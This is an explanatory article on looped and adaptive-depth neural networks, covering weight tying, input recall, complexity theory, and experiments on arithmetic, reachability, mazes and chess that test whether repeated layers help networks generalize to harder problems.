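# How recurrence and adaptive depth change what neural networks generalize to

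## What are recurrence and adaptive depth?

A looped network applies the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer, feeding the block's output back in as input each time. It can therefore do more computation than an ordinary network, which uses each layer once, without needing more parameters. Researchers also call this design recurrent depth, and they call it adaptive depth when the number of repetitions varies with the input. They are interested in it mainly because repeating layers may help a network solve harder problems than the ones it trained on, and because it allows more reasoning to happen in internal numbers that nobody can read as text.

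### Layers, parameters and the forward pass

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the network's outputs on the training examples are close to the right ones. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through the network from input to output. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) treats the number of layer-to-layer transformations in a forward pass as the natural measure of how long a network computes.

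The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single digits in many arithmetic experiments) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The vectors at any one stage make up the hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and starts another forward pass through the layers.

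A transformer layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This makes transformers quick to train, but it limits how much serial computation they can do, where each step needs the result of the step before. Within one forward pass, a vector can only draw on what the layer below has produced, so a model with 30 layers does 30 layers' worth of serial work per token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

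That is almost exact, but attention has to add up contributions from all T tokens, and adding T numbers in pairs takes about log₂ T rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and gives an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T. Doubling the length of the text adds eight steps to a bound of more than four thousand.

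Long addition shows why a fixed depth might matter. On paper, you add the columns from right to left, and each column needs the carry from the one before, so a hundred-digit sum takes a hundred steps. A 16-layer network that produced the whole sum in one pass and handled one column per layer would run out of layers at the seventeenth column. Language models partly avoid this limit because they produce the answer one digit at a time, with a new forward pass for each digit. If the lowest digit comes first, each pass needs to look only at its own column and the one before. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write sums in this reversed order, train models on numbers of up to 20 digits, and test them on numbers of 100 digits and more.

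### The looped update

In an ordinary network every layer has its own parameters. Weight tying means using the same parameters at several places, and a looped network ties them at successive depths. Let h(0) be the hidden state after the network has turned the tokens into vectors, and let f be the shared block. One application of f is a loop, and the whole network is the rule

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

applied as many times as one likes. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use this bare form. In one of their experiments the block has four layers. With one loop the model is simply a four-layer transformer, and with eight loops it has an effective depth of 4 × 8 = 32 layers and still only four layers' worth of parameters. Since the number of loops is not itself a parameter, a developer can train a network with a few loops and run it later with many.

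Looping saves memory but not computation. Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. It takes up the space of a 22-layer model but needs nearly as much computation as a 44-layer one.

For addition, we hope that f becomes a routine such as "do one column and pass on the carry". The same parameters would then add twenty-digit numbers in twenty loops and hundred-digit numbers in a hundred. The update rule makes this routine easy to express but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

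The bare rule has a weakness. The input enters once, at the start, and whatever an early loop overwrites is lost to the later ones. Recall, which many papers call input injection, supplies the original input x again at every loop:

h(r+1) = f(h(r), x)

In the addition example, the two numbers stay on the page while the carry moves along. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a more formal reason to want recall. Suppose a network runs until it reaches a fixed point, a hidden state that another loop leaves unchanged. Labovich proves that without recall, for almost all parameter settings, the fixed points are isolated, so the input can only select one from a predetermined set. With recall, the fixed point itself can shift as the input changes.

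Many looped language models repeat only their middle. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, split their model into opening layers P (the prelude), a repeated core R and closing layers C (the coda):

e = P(x)
s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s(r))

The opening layers turn the tokens into a processed input e. The core starts from random noise, s(0), and takes in e at every loop, so this is a network with recall. The closing layers turn the last state into probabilities p for the next token. The largest model in the paper has 2 opening layers, 4 core layers and 2 closing layers. It has only eight distinct layers, but its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 with 8 loops and 132 with 32 loops.

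*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses the same layout, which leaves some layers free to specialize in taking in the input or making the prediction. The experiment holds effective depth constant, so a model with more loops has a smaller core. Models with 2, 4 and 8 loops have roughly 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model of the same width. For almost any result about looping, it matters whether the looped network is compared with an unlooped one that has equally many parameters or with one that has equal effective depth and so takes about as much compute to run. A looped network that does better in the easier comparison won't necessarily do better in the other.

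Adaptive depth concerns the choice of r, the number of loops. Graves observes that the time it takes to pose a problem has little to do with the thought needed to solve it. Fermat stated his conjecture in the margin of a book, and proving it took three and a half centuries. A network with a constant loop count does the same amount of computation on every problem. One can instead set the count by hand for each problem, or add a stopping rule, fixed or learned, that ends the loops once a test is met. The count can also differ between tokens in the same sentence.

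### Recurrence over depth, over the sequence, and in writing

If tokens are laid out from left to right and layers are stacked from bottom to top, information in an ordinary transformer moves up at every step, and sometimes also to the right, when attention carries it to a later token. In a looped network, information that reaches the top of the looped block returns to the bottom at the same position, before the next token appears. This differs from the older, more common meaning of "recurrent" in machine learning.

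A classic recurrent neural network (RNN) instead recurs across tokens. It reads them one by one and computes its state at each token from its state at the previous one. Its serial computation grows with the length of the text, so a short but difficult question gets few steps. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that recurs over successive revisions of each token's vector, and the number of revisions does not depend on the number of tokens. Despite the word "looped" in its name, the *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) recurs across tokens, with a decoder that feeds its final state back at every position. With eight layers, it can track parity (whether a string holds an odd or an even number of ones) far beyond its training lengths, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer does no better than chance. The gain vanishes when the feedback is removed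 from the design, so recurrence across tokens can also supply missing serial steps.

Another variant, latent chain of thought, feeds the last layer's hidden state back into the model as the next input, in place of a token. Each "thought" requires a full forward pass and produces no text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, contrast this explicit feedback with looping, where the whole process stays inside the successive hidden states. They add that a looped model can be viewed as either a deep transformer with tied weights or a latent reasoner. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can simulate chain of thought, with several latent thoughts in a single loop, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they route hidden states.

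Written chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes to itself before it answers. Here too the model's output goes back in as input, but as tokens. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. He et al. train small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five objects into one, a task on which, by their analysis, a shallow computation can do no better than guess. With a written chain, the models solve every length tested, from 8 to 128, but accuracy falls to chance when the chain is erased.

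A loop and a written step therefore do a similar job, but a written step passes on one token from a fixed vocabulary, which a person can read, while a loop in the model of Geiping and colleagues passes on 5,280 numbers for every position, which nobody can read directly. A model can also use both. As Raschka notes, reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, although a model that gets more done before each token may need to write less.

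### What makes an input harder

Reports that a network "generalizes to harder problems" can mean several things, and addition is simple enough to keep them apart.

The most familiar case is a longer input. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines length generalization as success on problems longer than any in training, such as 20-digit sums after training on 10-digit ones. But length alone is a poor measure of how much serial work a problem requires. In the same paper, an ordinary transformer trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers counts almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Each new number requires the same small amount of work as the last, so constant depth is enough. Models can also fail on long inputs for reasons other than too little depth. McLeish and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty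 with long addition to the model failing to track each digit's place. Extra loops do not address that directly, and the paper's remedy is a better way of encoding position.

An input can also need more steps without being any longer. The sum 4,445 + 5,554 = 9,999 involves no carrying, while 4,445 + 5,555 = 10,000 sends a carry through every column. Depth extrapolation is success on problems that need more successive steps than any in training. Kohli and colleagues test it by training a model on questions that link up to, say, five facts and then asking it questions that link ten. They distinguish this from length generalization because it measures how many times a model can apply what it has learned to facts stored in its parameters. In their data, the number of steps and the length of the question still increase together, since each additional fact adds one token.

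The number of steps a problem needs also depends on the method. The column-by-column procedure for addition is serial, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention known circuits for addition whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. So a network that handles long sums well has not necessarily learned a long serial procedure.

Systematic generalization means handling new combinations of familiar pieces. Kohli and colleagues give the example query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires combining the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. They train a model on 40,000 single facts but leave 5% of them out of every two-fact training question, then test it on combinations of exactly those facts. The counterpart in addition would be a network that trained on 7 + 8 only in columns with no incoming carry and must now add 7 + 8 with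 a carry, in a sum no longer than those it trained on.

Finally, the test problem can differ in structure from the training problems. A network trained to add two numbers may be given five, or may be given the digits in the opposite order. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) treats the count of numbers as a dimension separate from their length. Extra loops repeat the routine the network has learned, so they help with five numbers only if that routine can add another number to a finished sum. Training on pairs does little to teach this.

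### A short history

Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016, which lets an RNN apply the same update a variable number of times to each input. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) counts the Neural GPU, which learned algorithms by repeating one shared step, among the ancestors from the same period. Dehghani and colleagues brought the idea to transformers in 2018. In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun considered the limit of infinitely many loops and built networks that solve directly for the fixed point h* = f(h*, x) instead of looping towards it. In 2025, researchers applied the approach to sizeable language models. Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens, and Zhu and colleagues trained the smaller Ouro models on 7.7 trillion. Nanbeige 4.2, which Raschka describes as the first notable open-weight model to take this approach,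 followed in 2026, trained on 28 trillion tokens.

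## Why would reusing the same layers change what a network learns?

Papers on looped networks often conflate two reasons why reusing layers might change what a network learns. The first is that loops give the network more serial steps, so it can compute things that a shallower network can't. The second is that tied weights force the network to apply the same operation repeatedly, so training may settle on a different solution from the many that fit the data. Researchers call a preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias.

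A block of 12 layers that runs twice is equivalent to a 24-layer network whose second half has the same weights as its first. An ordinary network with 24 separate layers of the same width can therefore compute everything the looped one can. If the looped network still does better at some task, the difference has to come from what training finds, not from being able to compute more.

### What extra depth makes possible

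Theorists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates with binary inputs and outputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and so the number of serial steps. In a threshold circuit, a gate can have any number of inputs and checks whether at least a set number of them are ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Attention fits into such a circuit because averaging over tokens is a kind of counting, which threshold gates can do in one step.

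The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Some simple-looking problems lie outside this class if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. One is the task that He and colleagues used, combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Another is reachability, which means deciding whether a graph (a set of nodes, some joined by edges) contains a path from node s to node t. Many chains of reasoning have this form, with facts as nodes and inferences as edges.

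Very little extra depth is enough for both problems, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove. Their network for reachability has 17 opening layers, a looped block of 2 layers and 1 closing layer. On a graph with n nodes it runs the block log₂ n times, rounded up. The method is repeated doubling. Let Bᵣ(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2ʳ edges leads from i to j. Then:

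B₀(i, j) is true if there is an edge from i to j, or if i = j

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are true

A looped network can work out whether node 9 is reachable from node 1 in the row 1 → 2 → … → 9 by doubling the length of the connections it has in each loop. It starts with only the single edges. The first loop joins them into every two-edge connection, including 1 → 3, 3 → 5, 5 → 7 and 7 → 9. The second loop joins these into 1 → 5 and 5 → 9, and the third joins those into 1 → 9. Walking along the row one edge at a time would take eight steps. For a thousand nodes, doubling takes ten loops instead of 999 steps. Doubling also uses the same rule in every loop, as a looped block must.

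The speed comes from handling every combination of i, j and k in parallel, so the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space. In each loop, the first layer of the block uses the blank token for (i, k, j) to check the two halves of a path, and the second layer checks whether this succeeded for any k. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. These depths are realistic, but even a 128-node graph needs more than two million blank tokens (128³), which is impractical.

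Other ways of adding computation do less for these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n. A transformer that writes only about log n steps of chain of thought also stays within TC⁰. Each written step passes on only one token, which matters a great deal when there are so few steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) likewise finds that looped computation uses parallelism more efficiently than written chains.

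When the written chain can be long, it probably has the advantage over looping. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with blank tokens, and a number of loops that grows as a power of log n for inputs of length n, can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve quickly. (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the level of NC they reach with a given number of loops depends on numerical precision.) Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably have no fast parallel solution, so a logarithmic number of loops probably can't solve them, although a long written chain can.

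Saunshi and colleagues prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can use m loops to reproduce the output of any ordinary transformer that writes m steps. The looped transformer needs a few more layers, slightly longer vectors and a few more attention heads. Its input is the original text followed by m dummy tokens, and each position stores a count of the loops. In every loop, attention passes the latest result one position to the right, a small network turns it into the next "written" token, and the positions already filled stay frozen. The looped transformer thus carries out the whole chain of thought without writing it, but it saves no serial steps, because each loop produces only one token. Each loop can do much more when the problem allows doubling.

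### Whether training finds these solutions

All of these theorems show that suitable parameters exist. Those parameters were worked out by hand, and gradient descent, the method that adjusts parameters during training, may never reach them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains ordinary two-layer transformers on reachability by having them determine which nodes in random 20-node graphs are connected. The models almost always classify every pair of nodes correctly on new random graphs, but almost never do on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Lack of depth doesn't explain this failure. In a simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance over which the network traces connections, so two layers cover paths of up to 3² = 9 edges, the length of the longest path in a ten-node chain.

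The networks had learned to call two nodes connected if both have many edges. This shortcut usually gives the right answer on random graphs. Ye and colleagues trace it to training graphs that contain paths too long for the network. Correct tracing doesn't help with those paths, but the shortcut does, so training strengthens it. When all the paths are short enough, the shortcut mostly causes errors on disconnected pairs, and training removes it. After the team removed graphs with paths longer than nine edges from the training data, the same two-layer transformer generalized to the chains. Adding layers while keeping the original data did not help.

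These experiments show that depth alone doesn't prevent a network from learning a shortcut that works on its training data. Loops might help by letting the network solve more of the training graphs, but the experiments didn't test this directly because they used separate layers throughout.

Training can also succeed. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) concerns an algorithm that finds the direction in which data varies most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result. A one-layer transformer learns precisely this update, with almost no gap between its training and test losses, and can then be looped when it is used. These conditions are about as favorable as possible, because the task is a single mathematical step that one layer can represent exactly.

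Merrill and Sabharwal ran a broader test, training ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers to follow sequences of rearrangements of five objects. For each depth d, they recorded the greatest length n at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 well, so doubling the length took about five more layers, close to the four that their theory requires for a network with separate layers. When they varied width instead, the width needed grew exponentially with length. So training can make good use of extra depth, at least on this task and with 100 million training sequences. None of these networks had tied weights, so the results don't show whether tying adds anything.

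### What tied weights favor

Answering this requires comparing looped and unlooped networks of the same effective depth, which Saunshi and colleagues first did on small artificial tasks. In one task, a network adds up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a network with 12 separate layers gets every answer right, a single layer gets none right, and a single layer looped 12 times gets 99.6% right. Depth evidently matters much more than parameter count for this task.

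They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. They compared a reference model, which has 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters, with blocks of 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers, both without loops and looped to an effective depth of 24. The 19 test tasks fall into four groups: closed-book questions, which test recall of facts; open-book questions, which come with a passage that contains the answer; school-level math word problems; and "reasoning primitives", which are tiny puzzles such as "If a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, what is d?" The table gives average scores for some of the models, along with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

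| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, no loops | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, no loops | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

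The looped models predict text worse than the 24-layer model and recall fewer facts, as expected of networks with far fewer parameters. But every looped model, including the one with only four layers, does better than the 24-layer model on the reasoning primitives. Since the 24-layer model could in principle compute the same things, this is evidence of an inductive bias. The evidence is weaker for math problems, where the 12-layer block looped twice does much better than the 24-layer model but the four-layer block looped six times does worse.

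Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and unlooped models at points in training where they predicted text equally well. The two scored about the same on closed-book questions, but the looped models scored higher on open-book questions and math problems, and much higher on the primitives. A looped model therefore seems to recall facts about as well as its overall skill at prediction would suggest, but to work better than that with information given in the prompt.

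Average performance on ordinary text can hide this split. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, fitted a formula in which running a block r times helps predict text as much as having r^0.46 separate blocks, or about 1.9 blocks at four loops. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion. For prediction alone, separate layers give better results for the same compute.

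If tied weights favor reasoning but weaken memorization, a network with similar but not identical layers might do well at both. Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers separate and added a term to the training objective that rewarded similarity between each block of four layers and the next, comparing the direction of their weights but not their size. When this term was weighted heavily, corresponding weights ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more, where 1 means the same direction. Perplexity was 7.38, almost the same as the ordinary model's. The score on math problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and on the primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. Even the score on closed-book questions rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5.

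This is perhaps the paper's cleanest evidence for a bias, because the two networks have the same depth, the same number of parameters and nearly the same perplexity. But a pull one tenth as strong lowered the primitives score to 42.5, below the ordinary model's, even though it slightly improved the math score. If similarity between layers simply produced better reasoning, we would expect a weak pull to give a small gain.

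### Storing facts and using them

The benchmarks in that comparison test many skills at once, and some of the answers may have appeared in a model's training text. Zhu and colleagues therefore studied memory and reasoning separately, using small models and invented data.

To test memory, they generated biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 fictional people, each with a name and five attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They drew the attributes at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model needed to store. They estimated how many it had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. Models of 1 million to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times.

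The second task requires almost no memory. The model sees an arithmetic expression with nested operations, such as (a × b) + c, and must immediately give the answer modulo 23 (the remainder after division by 23). This takes only a small arithmetic table, applied many times in the right order. On expressions with 24 operations, the hardest set, a network with 12 separate layers got 34.8% right. Three layers looped four times got 92.2%, with a quarter as many layers to store. Two layers looped six times got 78.0%, but six layers looped twice got only 35.1%. On the easier sets the gaps were small, and the six-layer block did slightly worse than 12 separate layers. At equal depth, looping helped mainly on hard problems and in the two networks that looped the most. The training data included expressions of every length up to the tested one, so these scores measure how well the networks learned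 the task, not whether they can handle longer expressions.

The third task combines the two demands. The model memorizes relations between fictional people and answers questions that link three of these relations, one more than in the questions of Kohli and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of all possible questions that the model saw in training from 2.5% to 25%. Models with more loops needed fewer distinct examples to learn the task, and they learned it faster from the same examples.

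Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of the doubling result for a graph whose edges are partly in the prompt and partly in the parameters, but they say it doesn't by itself explain the performance gap. They conjecture that tied layers need less data because training has fewer possible solutions to choose between. A network with separate layers that has to do three lookups in a row must learn to do them at several depths, and each of those layers could turn out differently. Tying the layers removes most of these possibilities, so fewer examples are needed to pick the right one.

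In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) look instead at the course of training. They conjecture that looping changes the loss landscape, the surface that training descends as it reduces error, so that a network that has learned simple patterns goes on to learn complex ones. In their small experiment, the unlooped network stopped improving on hard sequences early on, while the looped one later rose from 44.65% to 54.72%. But the experiment compared one layer applied once with one layer applied three times, so the looped network both reused its weights and was deeper. Three separate layers might have made the same late progress.

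### Whether the weights have to be tied

The experiment with similar layers suggests that exact tying isn't necessary. A training method called depth growing loosens the tying further. Developers train a shallow network for a while, copy some of its middle layers to make it deeper, and repeat until it reaches full depth. The copies can diverge as soon as training resumes, so every layer in the finished network has its own parameters, as in an ordinary network.

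*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared grown, looped and ordinary models with an effective depth of 24, trained on about 400 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 1.7 billion parameters. LIDAS and MIDAS are two methods for growing a model, and they differ in which middle layers they copy.

| Model | Closed-book | Math problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
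| 24 separate layers, ordinary training | 18.60 | 13.61 | 34.62 |
| 24 separate layers, grown (LIDAS) | 19.07 | 18.18 | 48.02 |
| 24 separate layers, grown (MIDAS) | 18.43 | 15.91 | 40.88 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 15.31 | 3.32 | 41.22 |
| 4 + (4 looped 4 times) + 4 layers | 17.00 | 6.91 | 39.88 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 15.10 | 3.35 | 33.84 |

The best grown model beats every looped model on all three measures, and growing used only about 80% of the ordinary model's training compute. The gain on reasoning primitives can therefore persist without tied weights. This also counts against the idea that tying helps only by restricting the networks that training can produce, since a grown network's layers end up as free to differ as an ordinary network's. However, its layers did start as copies, and perhaps that is enough to steer training towards a repeated procedure.

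The same table weakens the case for looping itself. Saunshi and colleagues found that 12 layers looped twice did better than 24 separate layers on math problems. Here the looped model scores 3.32, below both the ordinary model (13.61) and 12 layers without loops (5.42). The four-layer block looped six times no longer leads on the primitives either. The two teams used different training data, and Kapl and colleagues did not tune their training settings for looped models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the bias towards reasoning looks robust only for simple puzzles, and in this study only for looped models with about half as many separate layers as the ordinary model.

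Looped and grown models resemble each other internally. In an ordinary transformer, the last layers tend to make only small adjustments to a nearly finished prediction. Kapl and colleagues found that both looped and grown models still depended on their late layers. The contribution of attention also rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, matching the size of the block that the developers had looped or copied.

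The resemblance has limits, because swapping one pair of middle layers damaged the fully looped model far more than the grown one. The looped model with separate opening and closing layers was about as robust as the grown model, so the fragility may come from using one block for everything from reading the input to producing the prediction.

Similar patterns could arise from different causes, so Kapl and colleagues also intervened on finished models that had never looped in training, running a block of four middle layers more than once. On a task that involves copying words, this as much as doubled the accuracy of grown models, while the ordinary model rarely improved. One extra pass produced most of the improvement, a second usually gave the best result, and further passes often made the model worse.

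## Can a looped network solve harder problems than it was trained on?

A looped network can solve harder problems than it was trained on for some tasks, occasionally far outside its training range. One network trained on mazes 9 cells wide solved a maze 801 cells wide. But the clearest successes come from tasks where a harder problem needs more repetitions of the same step. Success also depends on the training method and usually requires more loops at test time than in training.

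### Prefix sums, mazes and chess

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained looped networks on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder versions. The networks were convolutional, so each layer updated every position in a string or image using only nearby positions. Each loop applied a block of four layers. For comparison, the team trained ordinary networks with separate layers and the same effective depth.

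The first task is prefix sums. At each position in a string of bits, the network must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The team trained the networks on 32-bit strings. A network with 11 loops solved 35% of 40-bit strings, and an ordinary network of equal depth solved 23%. When the team added loops at test time, the looped networks solved more than 90%. Ordinary networks stayed far behind even with 68 layers, the depth of a network with 16 loops. At that depth, each output can draw on as much of the input in both kinds of network, so access to more of the input doesn't explain the difference.

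The maze networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells and then had to mark the exact shortest path in 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 loops and more than 70% when run for 25. The chess networks trained on the 600,000 puzzles that players on the website Lichess found easiest and then had to find the best move in 100,000 harder ones. The looped networks again did better than the ordinary ones, but extra loops helped only a little. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that a puzzle's rating may be a poor measure of how much computation is needed to solve it.

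The outputs after each loop suggest how the network solves these problems. On prefix sums, the first bits settled first, followed by the later ones in order. In one maze, the network found the right path, kept it for two loops, and then got a few pixels wrong. To limit such overthinking, the team took the answer from whichever loop had the highest confidence.

### Recall and the progressive loss

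Going from 32 bits to 44, or from 9×9 mazes to 13×13, is a small extrapolation. Much larger problems need hundreds of loops, and these networks failed before reaching that many. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) added recall, which feeds the original problem back in at every loop, and changed the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.

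The standard loss scores the answer after a fixed number of loops, here 30. Many blocks can score well, including some that would be useless at loop 31. For example, the hidden state could contain a counter that lets the block do something special at loop 5 and assemble its answer at loop 30. Training never runs a 31st loop, so it would never expose the problem.

The progressive loss makes such a counter less useful. For each batch of training examples:

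1. Choose a random number n between 0 and 29, and a random number k between 1 and 30 − n.
2. Run n loops and keep the resulting hidden state, but don't trace any errors back through these loops.
3. Run k more loops and score the answer.
4. Adjust the block's parameters according to what happened in those k loops.

Suppose n is 12 and k is 5. The block then has five loops to turn a half-finished solution into the right answer. In the next batch, it might start from the state after loop 3 and have 20 loops. Loop 17 is the last loop in the first batch but not in the second, so a rule such as "finish at loop 17" would often fail. Training also doesn't reward the first n loops for passing a loop count to later ones. A step that improves any partial solution and leaves a finished one unchanged works in every case. The half-finished states also contain the network's own errors, so the block is trained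 to correct them.

This discourages counting but doesn't rule it out, since n is sometimes 0. When Bansal and colleagues always set n to 0, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90.3% instead of 97.1%, a modest difference given how much results varied between runs. In the full method, they combined the progressive and standard losses and tuned the weighting for each task. They used the progressive loss alone for prefix sums but gave it a weight of only 0.01 for mazes.

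The table shows each kind of network's best accuracy at any number of loops. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes or the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, and the looped ones ran at most 30 loops in training.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Looped | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Looped, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
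| Looped, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Looped, recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. The progressive loss mainly helped networks peak sooner on strings, after 237 loops instead of 466, and perform more consistently on mazes, where results with recall alone varied widely from run to run. The averages include only networks that trained successfully, reaching at least 99% accuracy on their training data. This excluded one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

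The best maze networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 and got a single pixel wrong in 20 of the others. The 801×801 maze took 20,000 loops, equivalent to 100,004 layers. To test whether the networks were still using the input, Bansal and colleagues stopped them after 50 loops and swapped in the hidden state from a different maze. Networks with recall dropped the other maze's solution and solved the maze in their input.

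### What the maze network learned

One of Bansal and colleagues' networks generalized better to larger mazes than to mazes with a different structure. None of its training mazes had circular routes, and all of them started at a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested it on mazes with and without these features in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. With 3,000 loops, it solved every maze they tried that had both features, up to 99×99. But when the start could have more than one exit, it solved only 72% of 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on. Accuracy also fell quickly as they added circular routes, and running more than 30 loops did not change the answers.

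The failures on circular routes resemble those of a simple algorithm called dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off every cell with only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal, until no dead ends remain. In a maze without circular routes, only the solution is left. But a circular route has no dead ends, so the algorithm leaves it in place. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with this algorithm on 143,000 mazes, and their outputs were identical on 98.8% of them, including mazes that the algorithm gets wrong. The match isn't complete, though, because a start with several exits causes errors in the network but not in dead-end filling.

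Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. They connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Training on more varied data only partly helped. Networks whose training data included some mazes with circular routes were more accurate overall, but they extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the team could identify.

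### Matching the number of loops to the input

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, first asked which tasks should suit a looped transformer. They built on RASP-L, a small programming language for describing what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. When a task can be solved by a RASP-L program, transformers tend to learn it in a way that works on longer inputs than those they were trained on. RASP-L has no loops, so Fan and colleagues extended the idea to tasks that can be solved by repeating a single RASP-L program, with the number of repetitions depending on the input's length.

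Parity and binary addition both qualify. For parity, each repetition combines one more bit with a running answer. For addition, each repetition replaces the two numbers with two new ones:

new first number = the digits that are 1 in exactly one of the numbers

new second number = the digits that are 1 in both, moved one place to the left

The second number holds the carries. If we start from 011 and 001 (three and one), the first repetition gives 010 and 010, the second gives 000 and 100, and the third gives 100 and 000. No carries remain, so the answer is 100, or four. Adding two n-digit numbers takes at most n + 1 repetitions.

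Fan and colleagues trained on inputs of fewer than 20 digits and ran one loop for each digit in the input. They scored only the final answer and gave the network no intermediate steps. The same block had to produce a correct 11-digit sum after 11 loops and a correct 12-digit sum after 12, which it can do by handling one more digit in each loop. The block can't rely on a constant number of loops, because the number depends on the problem. The progressive loss has the same effect by making the number of loops unpredictable.

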